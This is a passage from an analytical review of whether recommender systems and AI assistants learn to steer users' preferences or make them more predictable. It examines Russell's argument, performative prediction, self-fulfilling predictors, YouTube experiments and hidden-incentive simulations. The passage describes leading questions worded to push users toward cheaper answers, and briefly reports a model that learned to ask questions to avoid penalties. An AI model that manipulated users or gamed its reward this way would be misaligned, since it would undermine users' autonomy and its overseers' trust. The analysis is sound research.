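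*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as directly reflecting a user's true satisfaction. The answers are probably closer to it than watch time is, but they also depend on the user's mood and patience and on the wording of the questions.

Bayes' rule can handle unreliable answers if the system knows how unreliable they are. If half of all novices call themselves experts, the assistant can learn this from the log and discount the claim. It makes mistakes when reliability changes without its knowledge. Suppose the 90 percent question's reliability falls to 60 percent because the user has already answered four others and now clicks on anything. The assistant still expects acceptance to rise to 0.63, but it will rise only to 0.57. If being asked is as bad for the user as a 0.05 drop in acceptance, the assistant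 expects a net gain of 0.03 but causes a net loss of 0.03. It will also be too sure of its conclusion. If the user carelessly clicks "expert", the assistant will switch to long answers only after the user rejects two short ones, when one rejection should have been enough.

Users also get tired of answering questions. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, but a fifth question in a row is probably more annoying than a first. A user who gives up and leaves also loses whatever the assistant would have done for them.

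A deeper problem is that the formulas assume the user already has a preference for the question to uncover. Many people have no view on whether they like short answers until an assistant asks. They may then pick one, remember it, and judge later answers by it. The calculation treats this the same as discovering an existing preference, because the user's answer still reduces the assistant's uncertainty, predictions based on it come true, and acceptance may well go up.

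Developers could test whether asking users about answer length creates a preference by withholding the question from a random group and giving everyone a mixture of short and long answers. If the preferences existed beforehand, people who were never asked should lean toward one length or the other as consistently as those who were. Meta already sends its surveys to a random share of sessions, so it could make this kind of comparison, but its report does not include one. Newly formed preferences are not always bad. A question such as "who will read this report?" may help someone work out what they want, and they may be glad of it later.

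### Questions asked for a particular answer

Wording can also push people toward an answer. Suppose the neutral version of the 90 percent question is "Would you like a short answer or a long one?" Nine in ten experts ask for a short one, and nine in ten novices for a long one. If the assistant instead said, "Most people like the short version. Shall I give you that?", 98 percent of experts and 60 percent of novices might agree (these numbers are invented but plausible). The share of users who choose a short answer would rise from 50 to 79 percent, while the information gain would fall from 0.53 to 0.19 bits and the value of the question from 0.08 to 0.04.

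A system that asks only to learn has no reason to prefer the second wording, which makes "yes" more common but also weaker evidence. If the system's likelihoods are right, its beliefs after the answer must average out to its beliefs before. The leading question has a 0.79 chance of getting "yes", which implies a 0.62 probability of "expert", and a 0.21 chance of getting "no", which implies a probability of 0.05. The average is still 0.79 × 0.62 + 0.21 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5.

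The incentive changes if the system's score depends on what the user says. A company that pays for computing by the word saves money when users ask for short answers, so a system trained to reduce its costs would favor the leading version of the question. Asking can also earn a reward, as Cursor discovered when one of its models learned to ask questions to avoid penalties. And if people who have agreed to a short answer feel somewhat obliged to accept it, the leading question will raise acceptance without improving the answers.

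One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether the system's next output depends on the user's answer. If the output would be the same whatever the user said, the system did not need the answer to choose it. Requests for permission need more care, because the system does act on the answer but can go ahead only if the answer is yes. Even a question asked purely to learn may not serve the user. Li and colleagues warn that a model that is better at asking questions could be misused to get information out of people, and the formula for information gain has no term for whether people want to give it.

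## The argument that such systems make users more predictable

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the best-known argument that a system's incentives lead it to change its users in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Companies typically design the algorithms that choose social media posts and videos to maximize the chance of a click. Russell writes that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," which he thinks works better than showing people what they already like. Once users are more predictable, the algorithm can show them items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of these algorithms.

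On the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quoted this passage and asked for evidence. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubted that existing ones did. Russell's argument has at least four premises:

1. What the system shows people now changes how they respond later.
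2. Some of the states users can end up in are easier to predict, or easier to win clicks from.
3. The system's score includes those later responses.
4. Training, or some other kind of selection, finds the outputs that move users into those states.

If any of these is false, the system may still harm its users, but not in the way Russell describes.

### Changing people or informing them

zdgroff disputed the first premise, arguing that it is hard to change people's behavior in a way that makes them more predictable. He also distinguished preferences from information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel will click on more of its videos, but perhaps only because they now know it exists.

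Ozzie Gooen replied that the two are hard to tell apart, since it is hard to say whether groups divided over abortion differ in their preferences or in their information. He pointed to stories of people whose politics changed after long exposure to a news channel. If news channels can do this, an algorithm that leads people to them can too. zdgroff answered that these were anecdotes, probably with some confounding, and that such changes take prolonged exposure rather than one sitting.

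A system scored on clicks has the same incentive to give users new knowledge as to give them new tastes. But the distinction affects how bad the result is, because people often want a recommender to show them things they didn't know about. The first premise requires only that the effects last, and field experiments are better evidence on that than stories about relatives.

### Predictable users and profitable ones

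Russell moves quickly from "predictable" to "likely to click", but these are different properties. Each response has 0.29 bits of uncertainty for a user who clicks on 5 percent of what they see, and 0.47 bits for a user who clicks on 90 percent. The user who rarely clicks is therefore more predictable, but is worth almost nothing to a company that wants clicks.

Predictability helps such a company only when the user reliably clicks on something. For example, one user might click on half of all videos, while a partisan clicks on nine in ten from one political side and one in ten of all others. The partisan is more predictable on every video, and showing them videos from their side gets a click 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the other user. Russell's argument works for these two users, but whether people with extreme views generally resemble this partisan is an empirical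 question. Some may reject most of what a platform offers. Franklin (2022) makes the broader claim, in workshop slides, that recommending a narrow selection makes users more predictable, which benefits the system's owners even though they often don't intend it.

An invented example shows how the two goals differ. A service fills each session with one of three kinds of content, and the user either clicks or doesn't. One-sided content is less appealing at first, but users who have seen a session of it want more.

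| | Clicks, first session | Clicks, each later session | Clicks over two sessions | Uncertainty over two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.94 bits |
| One-sided | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.47 bits |
| Dull | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.57 bits |

A system that maximizes clicks in the current session picks varied content, which scores 0.6 against 0.5 for one-sided content. A system that plans two sessions ahead picks one-sided content, which scores 1.4 against 1.2 for varied content. A system scored on how accurately it predicts would pick the dull content in either case.

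A system could make its users more predictable in at least three ways. First, scoring it on accuracy favors whatever user states are easiest to predict, including boredom. Second, scoring it on favorable responses, such as clicks, acceptances or praise, favors states in which users give those responses, and predictability is a by-product. This second mechanism is the one in Russell's argument. Third, a model can narrow what people see and then retrain on the narrower data, creating a feedback loop even without an incentive to make users predictable.

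### When the score includes later responses

When developers fit a predictor once to a fixed log, steering users cannot lower its training loss, because training compares its predictions with responses users have already given. The model may learn from the log that people who have seen one-sided content click on more of it, but its loss would not fall if its predictions later turned more people into such users. The third premise is therefore false for this kind of training, though developers can make it true in several ways.

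One way is to add a planner, a separate program that adds up the predicted clicks over two sessions and picks the option with the highest total. If the predictor has correctly learned the numbers in the table, the combined system steers users toward one-sided content, even though nobody rewarded the predictor for influencing them.

Reinforcement learning can have the same result without an explicit plan, if the reward is the total number of clicks over many sessions. In zdgroff's thread, the commenter Flodorner pointed out that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. The method Facebook used can take later rewards into account, while simpler ones count only the immediate response. This made Flodorner more worried, but Flodorner noted that the description of the experiments didn't show whether a simpler method would have done as well.

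Retraining is harder to classify. Each round fits the model to past data, so no single round rewards influence. But if developers let a model make predictions, wait for the outcomes and then reward it for accuracy, the predictions can affect the data that determine the reward. Lukas Finnveden pointed this out in the comments on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), a post about a fictional prediction machine. He added that developers might think they were doing ordinary supervised learning when the process was closer to reinforcement learning.

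Finally, companies choose between versions of a service. Suppose a company tests two versions for ten sessions per user, and one happens to favor one-sided content. That version gets 8.6 clicks per user and the other gets 6, so the company keeps it. Neither version needs to plan ahead, and nobody at the company needs to know why it got more clicks. If the test had lasted one session, the company would have kept the other version.

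### Whether training finds the route

Even if steering would raise the score, training might not produce it. In the forum discussion, a commenter called reallyeli saw no reason to prefer Russell's explanation to a simpler one, that people click on extreme political content and so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them. Seeing it might make people more extreme and start a self-reinforcing cycle, but that change would not be why the algorithm showed it.

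Another commenter, SamClarke, questioned whether it mattered if an algorithm radicalized people "intentionally", since training keeps whatever model does best on its objective. reallyeli then dropped the word and asked whether training would still produce a model that showed as much extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks immediately.

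Russell's argument doesn't require the algorithms to have intentions or much insight. He writes that they "aren't particularly intelligent" but directly influence billions of people, in a sentence missing from zdgroff's quotation but included in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) similarly describes the usual approach to AI, in which people supply an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. The fourth premise depends on how effectively the machine does this. The commenter nora named two conditions, that people's preferences are malleable and that the algorithms are strong enough to detect this. She thought both were probably met but gave no data.

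If extreme content gets more clicks immediately and also makes people click more later, both explanations predict that the algorithm will show it, so its presence in people's feeds is poor evidence for Russell's explanation. To separate the two, reallyeli suggested giving an algorithm a choice between an item that many people will click on and one that fewer people will click on but that will polarize those who do. The invented example has this structure, because one-sided content does worse in the first session and can come out ahead only through its effect on later ones. zdgroff proposed exposing one group of people to a recommender, then putting them and an unexposed group in the same environment to see whether the exposed group was more predictable. That would test whether the recommender changes people, but not whether training favored its outputs because of that change.

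The most serious doubt about the fourth premise is zdgroff's point that any gain from changing people would be small compared with noise and with the gain from showing them what they already like. Suppose one-sided content raised later clicks to only 0.61 per session instead of 0.9. The service would lose 0.1 clicks in the first session and gain 0.01 in each later one, so it would need more than ten later sessions to come out ahead. It would never come out ahead if later clicks stayed below 0.6.

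The noise is less of an obstacle for a large company. With about 20,000 users in each group of a test, a difference of 0.01 clicks per session would be twice its standard error, and a platform with hundreds of millions of users can easily run such a test. An algorithm that adjusts itself after each click has a much harder task, because it has to connect today's click with one item it showed weeks ago among hundreds of others. So small effects are more likely to influence which version a company keeps after a long test than what an algorithm learns from moment to moment. Researchers have used simulated users, whose tastes they control, to check whether training finds such routes.

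### A loop without an incentive

Suppose a news service shows a reader 100 stories a week. It picks each at random from sports or science, in proportion to the reader's clicks on the two topics the week before. The reader likes both equally and clicks on half of whatever appears. If the reader happens to click on 27 sports stories and 23 science stories in the first week, about 54 of the next week's stories will be about sports. Nothing pulls the share back toward 50%, so it drifts at random until one topic gets no clicks for a week and is never shown again. This takes about 70 weeks on average.

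By then, the service can predict the topic of the reader's next click with certainty. The reader looks more predictable only because the service has stopped offering one of the two topics. The reader still likes both and still clicks on half the stories, so the service has gained no clicks, and no one scored it on accuracy.

Such a loop can also change people. Suppose the earlier service, which chooses between varied and one-sided content, plans only one session ahead but picks at random in one session in ten. Each session then has a 5 percent chance of being one-sided by accident. After 20 sessions, 64 percent of users will have had at least one such session. For them, one-sided content now gets 0.9 clicks against 0.6 for varied content, so the service keeps showing it. Eventually nearly everyone gets one-sided content, as they would from a service that planned two sessions ahead. The two-session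 planner, however, shows one-sided content to new users as part of its plan, while this service does so only by chance.

In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) describe the evidence for filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes as mixed, and observe that almost every paper seems to define them differently. People use all three terms for a narrowing of what users see, but none of the terms specifies whether users' tastes changed or whether the system gained from it.

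### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical theory of predictions that affect what they predict. They call such predictions *performative*. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result when a model with settings θ is in use. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

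PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it brought about gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that these can be different models. The same equations can describe a film service that prints its prediction beside each film, if people are more likely to click when the number is high:

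actual click rate = 0.6 + 0.3 × (printed prediction − 0.5)

If the service displays a prediction of 0.60, 63 percent of people click. It retrains and displays 0.63, and 63.9 percent click. Repeated retraining settles at the stable point, 0.643, where the prediction matches the click rate. The optimum, which has the lowest average squared error, is to display 0.75, although only 67.5 percent of people then click. The error is 0.225 at the optimum and 0.230 at the stable point. The optimum overstates the click rate by 7.5 percentage points, but it moves the rate further from 50 percent, which makes each person's response less uncertain. For an unpopular film, the optimum would be too low for the same reason.

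If the service printed the exaggerated prediction of 0.75, ordinary retraining on the results would lower it to 0.675 and eventually to 0.643. Developers would reach 0.75 only by searching for the prediction that scores best after people have seen it, for example by trying several versions and keeping the one with the lowest error. This search creates an incentive to influence people, and it can look like a harmless test of accuracy.

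Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close to each other. If the conditions for convergence aren't met, retraining may never settle. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, retraining can reach stability with neural networks too. One modified method slows retraining so that successive models don't differ too much.

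A stable model is not necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points lead to the model with the highest performative risk. It also notes that many real cases of performative prediction are partly self-fulfilling, so that predicting an outcome makes it more likely. A developer who sees only that predictions keep matching outcomes can't tell whether users would have behaved that way anyway or whether the model influenced them.

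### Predictors that fulfill their own predictions

The same problem could affect a powerful general predictor if people read its forecasts and act on them. In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), characters argue about whether a machine built only to make accurate predictions would begin to manipulate the world. An intern suggests that several predictions might each come true if the machine made them, so it would have to choose among them. A mathematician replies that training only adjusts the machine toward what it should have predicted, and that it might settle on a self-fulfilling prediction, cycle between predictions, or keep changing without ever settling.

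*Predictors as Agents* makes the case for worry in more detail. It describes a hypothetical predictor that learns to forecast what a camera in an AI laboratory will record. Bob suspects his coworker Alice of plotting against him and consults the predictor. If it forecasts that Alice will publicly denounce him, he spreads rumors about her, and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace, and she supports him. Either forecast would come true. The original argument was that the predictor would give the forecast whose outcome it could predict more accurately, and so would act like an agent even though its developers trained it only to predict.

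The author later added a note that this was wrong. Suppose the predictor picks forecasts at random, denunciation 70 percent of the time and support 30 percent, and each forecast comes true. Then 70 percent of the outcomes it learns from are denunciations, so training does not push the proportions either way, even if it predicts the details of a reconciliation much better than those of a quarrel. The proportions may drift by chance, like the mix of stories in the news example. The author still expected simpler self-fulfilling forecasts to become more common, because learning methods tend to favor simple patterns.

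Part of the worry returns if forecasts sometimes fail. In the comments on John_Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy described a predictor that estimates how often two outcomes, A and B, occur, and makes each forecast by drawing from those estimates. A forecast of B always comes true. A forecast of A comes true 99 percent of the time, and otherwise B happens. If the predictor forecasts B with frequency f, the frequency of B in the next set of outcomes is:

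f + 0.01 × (1 − f)

This is higher than f unless f is already 1. If f starts at 0.30, it rises to 0.307 after one round of retraining on the latest outcomes and to about 0.74 after a hundred. The predictor ends up forecasting only B, the more reliable outcome, although nobody rewarded it for choosing reliable outcomes. The direction of this shift depends on what happens when a forecast fails. If one in a thousand forecasts of B also failed and produced A, the predictor would settle at forecasting B 91 percent of the time.

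John_Maxwell himself doubted that a predictor would look for self-fulfilling forecasts by default. He gave the example of a well-known stock analyst who thinks a company's shares will still be overpriced in a month. If she publishes this, investors may sell and prove her wrong. To avoid that, she has to consider how her column will affect the price, then look for a forecast that stays true after people read it. An ordinary predictor doesn't take this extra step. Finnveden agreed for predictors trained on fixed data, but replied that if a predictor's forecasts affected the outcomes used to train it, training would favor versions that found self-fulfilling forecasts.

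Demski replied that a person and a predictor can reach the same result together, without explicit search. He imagined someone who often asks the predictor what they will do and, when they can, does what it says. This makes their behavior slightly more regular. The predictor learns the more regular pattern, especially the forecasts that worked best as suggestions, and the person becomes more regular still. Something similar could happen if an assistant keeps telling a user that they prefer short answers.

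Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, rejects the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that systems trained to predict people will look for ways to make prediction easier. He argues that training doesn't optimize them for long-term prediction. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call a predictor *myopic* if it makes each output the best prediction it can, rather than choosing early outputs to make later predictions easier. They assume this property when they discuss purely predictive models, and treat how likely training is to produce such a model as a separate question. A myopic predictor would not deliberately make its users easier to predict. But it could still drift toward reliable outcomes, as in Kosoy's example, or make a person more regular, as in Demski's, because neither process requires choosing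 one output for the sake of a later one.

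## Whether outputs change people lastingly

Russell's first two premises are that outputs have lasting effects on how users respond, and that some of the resulting states make users easier to predict or to get clicks from. Because these premises are about people rather than training, researchers can test both without access to a company's algorithm. Two careful attempts used political videos on YouTube.

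### A copy of YouTube with altered recommendations

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looked and worked like YouTube. They filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage and altered the recommendations YouTube attaches to them. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), covers three experiments with 7,851 people and more than 125,000 altered recommendations. The 2025 paper adds a fourth experiment.

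In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their politics and came back a week later to watch up to five videos. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from either side at random. Participants then picked each further video from four recommendations. Some participants, chosen at random, got a balanced algorithm, with two recommendations from the same side as the video they had just seen and two from the other. The rest got a slanted one, with three from the same side and one from the other. Everyone then answered the questions again. The answers about the policy formed a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

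The slanted algorithm raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. People picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points because the available videos had changed. The algorithm also affected how long some moderates stayed, but not in a consistent direction. In one experiment, those who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations. In another, those who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner. These are large differences for an average session of 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that these moderates leaned somewhat liberal and disliked getting one conservative video after another.

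Political attitudes hardly changed. Of the twelve comparisons between the two algorithms (four groups of people in three experiments), only two showed a statistically significant change in views on the policy. Both were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. A shift of 0.04 is equivalent to 16 percent of people moving one step on every five-point question. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect average effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The questions could also detect persuasion, since moderates in the slanted condition ended up with slightly different views depending on which side's video they saw first.

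Russell's argument depends more on later clicks than on attitudes. Moderates with the balanced algorithm always chose from two videos on each side, whatever they had watched before. Those who started with a conservative video later chose liberal videos about as often as those who started with a liberal one, so a single video had no detectable effect on later choices when the menu stayed balanced. With the slanted algorithm, the first video did affect later choices, but it also determined which videos were on the menu.

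The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Almost 90 percent said they had learned something new, regardless of which type of sequence they watched. New knowledge could change what people click on later even if their opinions stay the same.

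### Comparing real users with bots

The altered recommendations were not personalized, so these experiments do not show what YouTube recommends to someone with a long history of partisan viewing. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues studied this with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of a large panel of Americans. They deliberately included many people who watched a lot of far-right content, who accounted for about 1 percent of all histories.

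For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. Then they separated. The control bot went on to watch the 60 videos that the real person had watched next. The second bot always took the top recommendation beside the current video, the third picked at random from that sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored how partisan each video's channel was and compared the bots:

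user's preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

On average, real people watched more partisan videos than the bots that followed the recommender, for all three kinds of recommendation. If the recommender were pushing people toward extremes, the bots would have watched more. The gap was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos. It did not change as the bots went further into the sequence, so there was no sign of a rabbit hole. Watching several far-right videos in quick succession did not start one either, since real people watched more partisan content afterward than the bots did.

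In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a moderate user's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were similar to those for someone who had never watched far-right content. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage's adjustment further but made no difference to the sidebar.

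This method isolates what the recommender adds at a given moment, for a given history. It cannot test the first premise, because a bot has no tastes to change. If years of recommendations had already made someone more partisan, their viewing history would reflect it, and the formula would count the result as the person's own preference. A bot that picks at random also behaves differently from a partisan who looks through thirty recommendations for the one extreme video. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that YouTube feeds partisans ever more extreme videos, at least on desktop computers and since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not recreate the older version.

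### Years, minorities and other tastes

Neither study followed anyone for long. In the first two experiments on the copied website, Liu and colleagues surveyed people again about a week after they watched the videos, but did not analyze the answers because the immediate effects had been so small. That decision is reasonable for a single session, but small effects can add up over many sessions. If each session moved someone by 0.001 on the scale and the changes lasted, 200 sessions would move them by 0.2, although an experiment of this size could not detect the effect of one session. The changes might equally fade between sessions, or other influences might cancel them. Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

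An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If 1 percent of viewers moved halfway across the scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.005, well below what these experiments could detect. On a platform with two billion users, 1 percent is 20 million people. Liu and colleagues checked whether people reacted more strongly depending on their age, education, political interest or use of YouTube, and found no such groups, but the people who are susceptible may not share any of those traits. The bots covered extreme users well, but they only measured what YouTube would recommend to them.

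Politics may also be a poor place to look for changed tastes, because most adults already have opinions on issues like gun control. A recommender could plausibly create a habit much more easily where people may have no opinion yet, such as with a genre of music they have never heard or a game they have never played. Russell's argument applies to any content that gets clicks, so weak effects on political attitudes are only limited evidence against it.

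Finally, large companies can detect much smaller effects than these experiments could. Liu and colleagues struggled to recruit even their few thousand participants, and doubt that academic experiments will ever measure much smaller effects.

### Telling people what they will do

Recommenders rarely tell users what they predict, but an assistant may well tell a user, "You prefer short answers." In the film service from the previous section, showing people a prediction moved their behavior toward it. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, tested whether real people react this way. Each of their 754 participants received 200 points, worth £2, and decided how many to give to a stranger. Economists call this the dictator game because the stranger has no say.

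Before the decision, a program used each person's age, income and other background details to predict whether they would give at most a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. It had learned from about 15,700 decisions in earlier experiments. One group saw the program's predictions about them and another did not. In a third group, a person who had tried the program decided whether participants would see theirs.

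People who saw no prediction gave 35.8 percent on average, and people who saw one directly from the program gave 31.5 percent. Seeing the prediction therefore lowered the average gift, but it did not significantly change how far gifts fell outside the predicted range. Among gifts within that range, the average was about 5 points lower for people who had seen the prediction. There was no sign here of the self-fulfilling effect described in the film example.

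Gorny and colleagues expected people to defy predictions in order to feel free. In an exploratory analysis of part of the sample, participants who generally dislike being told what to do did tend to give less than the predicted range when they saw a prediction. But people in the third group, who learned that someone had decided not to show them their prediction, gave only about 29 percent, even though they had seen no prediction to defy. They may have been reacting to what they took as a slight.

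The predictor was also weak. It was right 62 percent of the time on its test data, compared with 33 percent for random guessing, and participants heard only about that comparison. But about 70 percent of the past decisions fell in the middle range, so a program that always predicted the middle would have done better. People might react differently to a prediction that seemed to be based on close knowledge of them. The experiment also measured only one decision, made moments after the prediction, so it provides no evidence about lasting change.

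### Weeks and months with an assistant

*Tailored to you* (2026) studied personalized language models over several sessions. As time went on, participants found the chatbot more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and volunteered more information about themselves. These changes were equally large in every experimental group, so personalization does not explain them. The study still shows that people's responses to an assistant change with use, as the first premise requires. It cannot establish whether feeling closer led people to disclose more, or whether the changes would outlast the study.

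*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closer to showing a change in preference. In its experiments, after sharing their emotions with an AI system once, people were more likely to choose an AI system over a human the next time. An assistant that gains from being chosen would benefit from this shift whether or not its developers intended it. However, participants made the second choice immediately, so the experience may just have been fresh in their minds. The researchers therefore went on to study daily use over a month, in collaboration with OpenAI. The one-off experiments also cannot distinguish a new taste for AI support from the discovery that it was better than expected.

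*PRISM-X* (2026) covers a much longer period and suggests that people's preferences about AI behavior are stable. In 2023, participants in an earlier study described in their own words how an AI system should behave. About 22 months later, researchers showed 530 of them their old answers, and 488 (92 percent) agreed that the answers still represented their preferences. This is weak evidence against influence, because it is easy to agree with one's own words, and someone can keep the same general principles while coming to rely on an assistant far more. The study also had no comparison group that had avoided chatbots in the meantime.

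*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) measured behavior in a four-week fitness study of 31 people, some of whom saw AI-generated images of their ideal selves. They outperformed the control group throughout, but their improvement slowed after two weeks. These users wanted the change and were still seeing the images, so the study offers little evidence about what would remain once they stopped seeing them.

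### Measuring predictability itself

None of these studies measured whether people became more predictable over time, so Russell's second premise is even less tested than his first. Measuring this would require tracking how varied each person's behavior is, or how well a fixed outside model predicts it.

Companies already have what looks like the right measurement, since they routinely track how well their models predict users. But a falling prediction error does not show that users have changed. A model's average loss has two parts:

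average loss = uncertainty in the user's responses + cost of the model's mistakes

The first part is the entropy of the responses, which remains even if the model knows the true probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. An invented user who clicks on 70 percent of what a service shows illustrates the difference:

| | True click rate | Model's prediction | User's uncertainty | Average loss |
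|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.88 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Model has learned | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| User clicks more, model frozen | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.47 bits | 0.64 bits |
| User clicks less, model frozen | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.47 bits | 1.61 bits |

The loss falls between the first two rows even though the user hasn't changed, only because the model has learned the click rate. A longer history for each person or a larger model also lowers the loss, even if the user stays the same.

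Freezing the model removes this problem, because any later change in its loss must come from the users or from what the service shows them. But a frozen model's loss measures whether people have moved toward the model's predictions, which is not quite the same as whether they have become more predictable. In the last two rows, the user has become equally predictable, yet the frozen model's loss falls in one and rises in the other.

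The sharing game had a frozen predictor of this kind. Gorny and colleagues ran the same program for every participant, including those who never saw the result, so differences between the groups could not come from the program's learning. The program's accuracy is also a coarse measure that can miss a change. A participant who went from giving 45 percent to giving 35 percent would stay in the middle range, so the accuracy would be the same.

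A better test would train a new model from scratch for each period, with the same design and amount of data, and measure its loss on responses it had not seen. Everyone would need to choose from the same options during the test. Otherwise people could look more predictable, or their behavior less varied, merely because the service had stopped offering alternatives, like the news reader who ended up with only one topic. The test would also need a randomly chosen group that had used an unpersonalized version of the service, because people's habits may settle with time anyway. This is close to the comparison zdgroff proposed in 2021, with repeated measurements added.

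Because some people click selectively to train the system, the researchers would also have to convince participants that their choices during the test would not affect what they saw afterward.

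## Simulated tests of whether systems learn to steer

The fourth premise, that training finds outputs that change users, is the easiest to test without people, because researchers can decide exactly how simulated users react. Three experiments published between 2020 and 2025 did this with increasingly realistic simulated users. In all three, the designers made sure that a system could score higher by influencing users, then tested whether ordinary training would lead it to do so.

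### An incentive that an outer loop reveals

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with two small tests that involve no users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data, as when a recommender drives away readers whose behavior it predicts poorly. An incentive to cause such a change is "hidden" if the learner does not act on it.

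In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers at every step and is scored on its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each would be best if the predictions had no effect on the numbers. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total error of 2. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to that number's error but removes the first number's error, for a total of about 1.25. A recommender would do something similar if it gave up some accuracy now to make its users more predictable later.

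The second test is a game that the learner plays against its own previous move. These are its rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is behaving as if its influence on the next round's reward also counted.

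With ordinary training, the learners almost never pursued the hidden incentive in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and, at regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring fifth replace the worst-scoring fifth. They did not change how the learners were scored. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often sacrificed current reward for future reward. Each learner still adjusted only to its immediate reward, but those that had happened to cooperate earlier were getting higher rewards as a result when the outer loop compared scores, so it copied them. A company that keeps whichever version of its service gets the most clicks is also running an outer loop.

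The outer loop had this effect even when it compared the learners after every step, and so looked no further ahead than they did. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, which makes cooperation look rewarding. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward each action brings, sometimes made the same mistake without an outer loop. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it a particular starting point. A learner set to ignore the future may therefore not act that way.

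Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then makes a sacrifice that raises the score of whichever rival arrives next. In both tests, swapping brought the behavior back close to its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of only ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

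Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Simulated readers became more interested in a topic when they saw it in the top position, and they visited more often if they liked the top article. A small neural network predicted which article each reader would click, and the outer loop kept the most accurate of 20 such networks. Accuracy rose faster with the outer loop, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

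Some of this would have happened anyway, because the designers built the shifts into the simulation. Comparing networks of equal accuracy is more informative. Above 60 percent accuracy, those selected by the outer loop had changed their audience more than the others; at low accuracy, they had changed it less. This is the only one of the three experiments that scored its learners on accuracy, so it is the closest to Russell's claim that systems make people more predictable. But part of the gain came from a change in who used the service, which can happen without anyone's tastes changing.

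Context swapping did not help the news service. The copies of the audience started out identical but changed in different ways, so a network that moved to another copy then served readers with different interests. Groups of real users also differ, so the method may be hard to apply outside simple tests.

### A recommender that polarizes first

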